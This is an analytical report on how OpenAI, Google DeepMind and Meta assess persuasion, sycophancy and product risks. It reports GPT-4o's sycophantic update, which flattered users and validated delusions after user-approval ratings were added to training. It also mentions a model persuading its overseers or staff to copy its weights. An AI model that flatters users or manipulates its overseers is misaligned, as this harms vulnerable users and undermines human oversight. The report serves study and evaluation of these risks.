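OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists three ways the company would handle persuasion outside the framework. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI says it continues to study the persuasive and emotional effects of its models. It also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling where AI-generated content comes from.

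Most of these measures apply after release, and OpenAI attached no threshold to any of them. They could still do some good, and investigations of real misuse may reveal things that a laboratory test would miss. A High score for persuasion could have stopped a launch under OpenAI's 2023 framework, but not under the version in force from April 2025. The European code, however, now obliges its signatories to assess manipulation.

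The restriction on campaigning also works only if OpenAI notices a breach. If an operator uses a model to hold thousands of private conversations, outsiders may see little to report, and OpenAI would have to distinguish those conversations from ordinary political discussion.

### Objections to the change

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that researchers were split the day after the announcement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting to a change other than the removal of persuasion. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned, or further trained, for a particular kind of misuse. In the 2025 version, fine-tuning appears as a testing method only as an example of what OpenAI might do when it plans to release a model's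 weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Adler also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected to OpenAI's removal of persuasion. She argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Her argument challenges the severity criterion. Serious harm to a vulnerable minority would not meet a threshold of thousands of deaths, so OpenAI would have to catch it under its ordinary policies.

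Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given the growing persuasive power of language models. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, though he offered no evidence of that. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Her concern applies to any framework a company can rewrite itself, whether or not revenue was OpenAI's motive.

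An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, because developers find it hard to test before release and its harm is more ambiguous than that of a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He is right that the harm is ambiguous. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and a test of persuasive power alone would count that as a danger. The difficulty of testing is a weaker reason to remove persuasion, because OpenAI had created the research categories for risks it couldn't yet measure well.

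Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, saw a race to the bottom in a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause sets four conditions, and OpenAI decides whether it has met them: it must confirm that the rival's release has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

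### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" as a misuse risk, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of its interactions with them. The change must also be enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

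This threshold is narrower than OpenAI's old category, which graded any persuasive ability, because it requires a link to harm. It is also much vaguer. Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe scale and doesn't say which contexts are high-stakes or how large a change in belief counts as substantial. It calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it "nascent".

Even so, if a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind cannot deploy it externally until the company has produced a safety case and an internal governance body has found the case adequate.

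Google DeepMind explains only briefly why it chose manipulation, saying that its early research pointed to it as one of four areas where severe risks seemed most likely to arise. It says it has developed specific scenarios for each area, but the framework doesn't include them.

The framework uses a scale from the research organisation RAND to recommend how well developers should protect a model from theft once it reaches each threshold. For manipulation it recommended level 2, the same as for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It argued against a higher level on the grounds that the harm would come more slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

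Persuasion fails OpenAI's fifth criterion for almost the same reasons. The two companies could agree on the facts and still reach opposite results, because OpenAI uses speed and reversibility to decide whether to list a risk, while Google DeepMind uses them to decide how much security a listed risk needs. Google DeepMind's approach keeps someone responsible for testing a slow-moving risk without treating it as equal to an engineered pandemic. The drawback is that the threshold is so loosely defined that outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed it.

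A Google DeepMind representative said the company had new tests that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model explicitly steered, or a model with "non-explicit" steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. The company wants to measure both efficacy, or how well manipulation works, and propensity, or how readily a model attempts it. Propensity is a useful addition because the framework's definition covers only deliberate misuse, and a model might manipulate people without being asked.

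Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, left the wording of the manipulation threshold unchanged in April and still called it exploratory. It raised the recommended security level to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups, as it did for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, covering CBRN weapons and misalignment but not manipulation. A model that manipulated people on a moderate scale would therefore still fall below the only manipulation threshold.

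### AI against expert human persuaders

Since both decisions, researchers have produced much better evidence of how persuasive these models are. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers, including Hackenburg, work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which funded the study.

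In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and the researchers measured every effect against that group. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade mainly with information.

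For the human side, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the best amateur persuaders. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second round after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. A British fundraising firm supplied professional canvassers.

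| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The leads in the table are averages across studies, except the lead over coached debaters, which uses only the AI conversations from the same study. By that same-study measure, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching narrowed the gap. But the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual beat the AI average in the main analysis.

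The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached group disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Hackenburg and others had already found in earlier experiments that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

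Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of that partner's claims were false. So the method isn't harmful in itself, but it would work about as well for spreading falsehoods as for spreading accurate information.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the firm, which had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p over the control group, compared with about 7p for the canvassers.

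In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy attitudes, most of them about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. Unlike the original experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

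### What the results imply for severity

These results are mainly about capability. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, a model that beats champion debaters in conversation has clearly passed Medium, which meant matching a typical person. It's nowhere near Critical, since a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is far from making almost anyone act against their own interests. It's hard to say whether it reaches High, because OpenAI never explained how to compare a chatbot with a "country-wide change agent". If OpenAI had kept the category, its staff would at least have had to settle that question before releasing the next model.

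The experiments also support the view that persuasion meets some of the 2025 criteria. They show that researchers can measure persuasion with large samples and realistic opponents, which weakens the argument that it's too hard to test. They also support the case that the risk is net new, since the AI's advantage came from speed and quantity, which a campaign would gain by replacing paid staff with a model. But the follow-up counts against calling the harm irremediable, at least after one conversation.

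The experiments provide very little evidence about severity. Nobody in them lost more than £1, and changing a rating on a policy question is not the same as changing a vote. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and a campaign would struggle to hold most people's attention for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is. They also note that the AI was talking to strangers, so it might have no advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

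The harm could still be large, because people may talk to the same chatbot every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned model could try to persuade the people responsible for checking it. That would require convincing only a few employees once, so it would matter little that changes in opinion fade over ten months. OpenAI's 2023 tests, in which a model tried to persuade staff to copy its weights, resemble that danger more closely than any survey of policy attitudes does.

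## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: a known risk with no release test

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing the framework that dropped persuasion, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was flattering them and agreeing with almost anything they said. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means giving answers that please the user even when they are worse or less honest.

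Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collected some of the complaints. One user had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth". Another said that after an hour's conversation, ChatGPT was insisting they were a divine messenger. These are users' own accounts of single conversations, but OpenAI confirmed the general pattern. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, says the updated model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

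As a first fix, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI already knew about the risk. In August 2024 it had warned that people might develop an "emotional reliance" on GPT-4o, after seeing test users form attachments to the model (AllSides, 2024). Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured whether a model followed that rule.

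### The review that the update passed

OpenAI's account of 2 May describes how it then reviewed updates to ChatGPT. The process had several parts, and only some of them could clearly stop a launch:

| Part of the review | What OpenAI checked | Could a bad result block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | OpenAI doesn't describe these as blocking |
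| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time talking to it | Only if OpenAI chose to act on their impressions |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, but OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress |
| Frontier-risk tests | Severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for potentially frontier models | Yes |
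| Red teaming | Resistance to known harms and signs of new ones, for frontier models or risky new products | OpenAI says it gave the results weight in the final decision |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who tried the new version | OpenAI doesn't describe these as blocking |

The tests that could most clearly stop a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse. A sycophantic model harms its own user, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran the frontier-risk tests on this update, but a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would not have measured sycophancy.

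A Georgetown Law brief lists OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework among several worrying moves before the update. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI's 2023 levels graded a model's power to change people's beliefs, while a sycophantic model mostly strengthens beliefs they already hold. The brief also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The cuts may have made mistakes more likely in general, but more time with the same tests wouldn't have exposed the sycophancy.

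The offline evaluations "generally looked good". OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and mirroring, but it hadn't yet brought their work into the release process. It also hadn't explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers still reported that the model felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between a vague warning from its testers and good results from its evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". On the day OpenAI published its account, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that he thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting those results over its testers (Willison, 2025).

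Users' approval was poor evidence against the testers' warning, because people in a short trial will probably like a model more if it has become too eager to please. Still, OpenAI had some reason for its choice. Nobody had told the decision-makers exactly what was wrong, and a company that withheld every update a tester found slightly odd would release very little.

This was mainly a gap in the review and only partly an accepted risk. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, so it had no finding to weigh against the benefits of launching. It did accept some risk by launching despite a warning that nobody had explained. OpenAI's account doesn't say who made the decision, and Georgetown Law listed the approval process and who was accountable for it among its open questions.

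### How the thumbs-up signal may have contributed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The model's behaviour depends on the weight OpenAI gives each signal.

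For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so training favours honesty. OpenAI then adds user ratings, which score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, and gives them 40% of the total weight. The honest answer now scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the main signal still scores honesty higher.

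OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

If the explanation is right, it also helps explain why the A/B tests missed the problem. They relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. In its first account, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

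### Launch-blocking rules and the delay in testing

OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or problems with personality. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' warning in April could have been enough to stop the update.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let some users try certain models early in return for feedback, and would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be minor, and it published system cards only for big launches, so outsiders had little chance to notice that a test was missing. At the end of July, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone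 independent to verify them.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies. But OpenAI still had no standard release tests for emotional reliance or for emergencies such as psychosis and mania. It announced these tests on 27 October, six months after the rollback, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

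The emotional-reliance test concerns unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, such as when someone neglects relationships or obligations because of it. The mental-health test covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results for both. OpenAI ran them on the version of GPT-5 from 15 August, which it had released before the tests existed, and on an update from 3 October. Each score is the share of responses that didn't break OpenAI's policies, as judged by another AI model:

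| Test | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August model's two lowest scores among the 13 categories were in the two areas for which OpenAI had no test when it released the model. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases in which its existing models had done badly, so the low scores don't mean that ChatGPT mishandled most such conversations. Choosing such cases would also have lowered the first scores and left plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to good and bad responses to teach the models and to track their performance.

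Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance. These figures aren't directly comparable with the automated scores, which use an earlier version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable, so even a well-designed test will include responses that experts grade differently.

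OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 500 million weekly users, that would be roughly 750,000 and 350,000 people. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a lot. Even so, the estimates help explain why a small A/B test was a poor way to find this kind of harm, because most of the people in it would have had no such problem.

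### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI confirmed in the GPT-5.1 system card that both new tests had become part of its pre-release safety review. GPT-5.2 did better than earlier models on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider set of difficult prompts, and it matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety category. Astra also did better than Sol on a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18.

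These comparisons would probably reveal a sudden decline like the one in April 2025 if it fell within a category that OpenAI tests. They are less useful for judging whether a model is safe enough, because they only measure it against the previous model. Georgetown Law noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the internal benchmarks it used to decide when a model was ready.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the system cards for GPT-6.2, a later model, include tests of whether it follows the principles of the Model Spec. Those tests could cover sycophancy, though OpenAI's summary doesn't mention it by name. Most of the other failures in the summary are things AI agents might do, such as attack systems outside their task, expose sensitive data or obey unauthorised requests from other agents.

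OpenAI has also published MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations. More than half involve no acute distress, which matters because a sycophantic model can give bad advice about an ordinary quarrel as well as in a crisis. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good response and a third reviewed them. OpenAI's researchers found that models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, so the results are not independent clinical validation.

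Outsiders have begun to check as well. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. It reported in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggled when suicide came up in fiction or roleplay. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for support, which made the simulations more realistic but the study less independent of the companies.

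Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses technology for children, was more critical. Its testers used ChatGPT accounts set up for teenagers and found that the chatbot failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals they considered necessary, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. The institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, which would, if anything, give it a reason to be lenient.

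### Harms that build up over a conversation

A safety test can miss the risk it was designed to find if the test conversation is too short. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in brief exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later, which a test of only the first reply would not detect.

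A *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026, summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, linked extended ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Such links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, and some cases involved models other than GPT-4o. People had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that legal filings used OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 to argue that the company's testing for these behaviours was badly inadequate.

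Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives recommendations for designing such tests, based on the company's own experience. It points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the claim means only that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It recommends that a safety test measure whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, which depends on what the user needs as well as what they ask for.

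Many tests count refusals instead. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on such a test but leave a person in crisis without support, which Anthropic counts as a failure in itself, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Refusal rates would be no better at detecting sycophancy, because the users who received bad encouragement from GPT-4o had often asked for nothing a model should refuse.

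Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests because people often get harmful help gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner and asks a series of questions that seem harmless on their own. Together, the questions suggest that the user is planning a romance scam against vulnerable people.

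To test for this, Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user. Unlike a fixed script, the simulated user can respond to what the tested model writes by pressing harder, changing the subject or offering a new excuse. Each run may go differently, so developers have to repeat the test. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation.

This rule is stricter than an average over all responses, and the difference can be large. OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, a 50-reply conversation would have about a 40% chance of at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the real figure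 lower, and OpenAI's test conversations are harder than normal ones. Even so, someone who talks to the model for hours is much more likely to encounter a violation than a 99% score per response suggests.

Anthropic's rule still has a weakness when the harm is sycophancy. In a romance scam, the model usually gives away too much in some reply, but a sycophantic model might convince a user of something dangerous by agreeing a little too readily 50 times, without any single reply breaking a rule. To detect that, a grader would have to judge the direction of the whole conversation. Anthropic warns that AI graders can miss harmful content and tend to rate longer answers more highly, and it recommends checking them against human experts.

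OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Some of Astra's tests on self-harm and violence use conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from context. OpenAI reported significant gains on all of these tests. It says it is still expanding its alignment tests into areas including longer interactions.

Some people return to a chatbot every day for months while it remembers earlier conversations, and even a long simulation covers only a small part of that use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to make results informative beyond the settings evaluators test. OpenAI has some evidence that tests remain useful for comparing models. In a study of whether models respect warnings, those that did better on the test also tended to do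 better in real use, although some models behaved differently in the two settings. OpenAI has not reported a similar comparison for emotional reliance, where the harm may take weeks to appear.

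## Meta: who decides which products get a risk review

OpenAI's staff reviewed the GPT-4o update but had no test for sycophancy. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the main dispute since 2025 has been whether a person examines a new product at all before launch. Meta's product risk review covers everyday matters such as privacy, children's safety and harmful content. A separate framework for extreme risks covers only cyber, chemical and biological harms.

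### What the privacy settlement requires

Meta is legally required to do part of this review. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, that it had misled users about who could see their information. In 2019 the US government accused it of breaking that settlement, and the company paid $5 billion and accepted stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires it to carry out a privacy review before introducing any "new or modified product, service, or practice".

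The review has to assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against them, and whether users have had enough notice. The company must record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the risk is material, as it may be with a product for minors or one that uses health data, the company must also write a longer report. This has to list any safeguards it knew about but didn't adopt, with the reason for each.

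An outside assessor, chosen by the company and approved by the FTC, receives these reports every quarter. The assessor also examines the whole privacy programme every two years for 20 years and can't rely mainly on management's statements.

The order therefore gives Meta no choice about which products to review, but it covers only risks to the privacy, confidentiality and integrity of users' information. "Integrity" here means protecting data from destruction, corruption or falsification, whereas Meta's staff use the word for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Meta might have to write a full report on a chatbot for teenagers, but the report could cover only the teenagers' data and not how the conversations affect them.

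Even for privacy, Meta identifies the risks itself, at least once a year, and designs safeguards for the material ones. The order doesn't require a person to carry out each product review, and it requires Meta to adjust its programme when more efficient technology becomes available. The order didn't cover Meta's reviews of harm to minors and toxic content, so it didn't limit how Meta could change them.

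### The questionnaire and the "instant decision"

In May 2025, two NPR journalists, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported on internal documents that showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until recently, people had done almost all of them, and a product team couldn't release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. A slide described the new process:

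1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system returns an "instant decision" that identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team checks that it has met the requirements, then launches.
4. People review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback. This is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

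The questions largely determine what such a review covers. NPR did not publish Meta's questions, so the following example is invented. Suppose a team wants a chatbot to remember earlier conversations. The team might have to state what the chatbot stores, for how long, and whether under-18s can use it, and the software could then require a way to delete memories. If no question covers whether users might become dependent on the chatbot, the team could answer honestly, meet every requirement and launch without anyone considering that risk. Any fixed form has this weakness. A human reviewer could miss the risk too, but could also ask a question that wasn't on the form.

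Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A former executive, who spoke anonymously, expected more products to launch faster and with less opposition, causing more harm that Meta would notice only afterwards.

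Meta's privacy teams may also have lost some authority over decisions to delay products. *The Information* reported in February 2025 that this might happen, according to EMARKETER, a market research company.

### Meta's defence of automation

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said the system applies rules people have written in advance, for example on deleting data, and sends any issue it flags, or any area the rules don't address, to a person.

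Sherman confirmed that teams would fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision. He said the process would begin with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and would probably expand to areas such as copyright. Many changes to teenagers' accounts are surely trivial, even though youth protection sounds like a poor candidate for low-risk automation. But someone, or some software, has to classify a project as low-risk before anyone has reviewed it, and that classification depends heavily on the team's answers. Sherman's assurance about areas the rules don't address also holds only if the system can detect those areas.

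The case for some automation is still strong. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks. Meta says it does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and even 20,000 would mean about 80 per working day. Software can apply a known rule consistently to all of them.

The older, mostly manual process also had serious problems. Protiviti, the outside assessor, reviewed Meta's privacy programme for the six months to April 2021 and found that its main elements were in place but needed "substantial additional work". The FTC cited these findings in its 2023 *Order to Show Cause* and said it had reason to believe that Meta had failed to set up an effective programme. The FTC redacted the details on product reviews from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers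 overlooked risks or mostly kept poor records.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. The ban would let the assessor, an outside firm, hold up every launch, but the firm would judge only how Meta handled information. The FTC also wanted to stop Meta making money from minors' data. Meta told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the allegations were "without merit" and that it had invested more than $5.5 billion in the programme since 2019.

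Meta also challenged the FTC's powers under the US constitution. A judge paused that case in June 2025, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*. Yuan and Swift (2026) reported in *FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy settlement* that in April 2026 the US government was opposing Meta's latest attempt to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement. The FTC had proposed the ban on launches three years earlier but still had not imposed it.

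### Changes since NPR's report

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, said technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* said the cuts seemed to fall on the teams responsible for complying with the FTC settlement, though its author didn't know how many people worked on compliance in total.

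By March 2026 Meta was turning its privacy review into a company-wide "Risk Review", according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). AI now fills in much of the paperwork and scans product proposals during development, which could make the review less dependent on what a team chooses to write on a form. Protti says that in most cases the AI does a "first pass" while experts check for accuracy, which suggests more human involvement than the 2025 slide did. But he also says the goal is to make manual processes "the fallback", and he doesn't make clear whether the experts check every decision or only a sample.

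Protti says the new system finds problems faster and more accurately, but he gives no error rates or comparison with human reviewers. The FTC's assessor can test that claim for privacy reviews, but the order gives the assessor no such role in reviews of youth safety or harmful content, which Meta has put through the same system.

The system also checks new products against a library of policies and regulations, so it depends on the quality of those policies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that AI can't accurately assess social risks or make up for flawed policies at Meta. It cites the company's rules for chatbots as an example.

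### The rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report.

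According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules allowed a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Someone had therefore considered sexual content involving children and set a limit that most people would find shocking.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about the rules, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations and admitted the company had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to provide the updated document. The rules had also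 allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta did not comment on that example.

If the passages were a mistake, the approvers may have signed a very long document without reading every example, which is hard to rule out for any single sentence. But documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, made public in January 2026, show that senior staff had argued over romantic chatbots and minors two years earlier.

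### The safety staff's warnings

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic AI characters under 18 for adults, according to Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026). Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, seems to have accepted this, since an employee reported that he wanted to stop adults from using such characters for romance and to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers.

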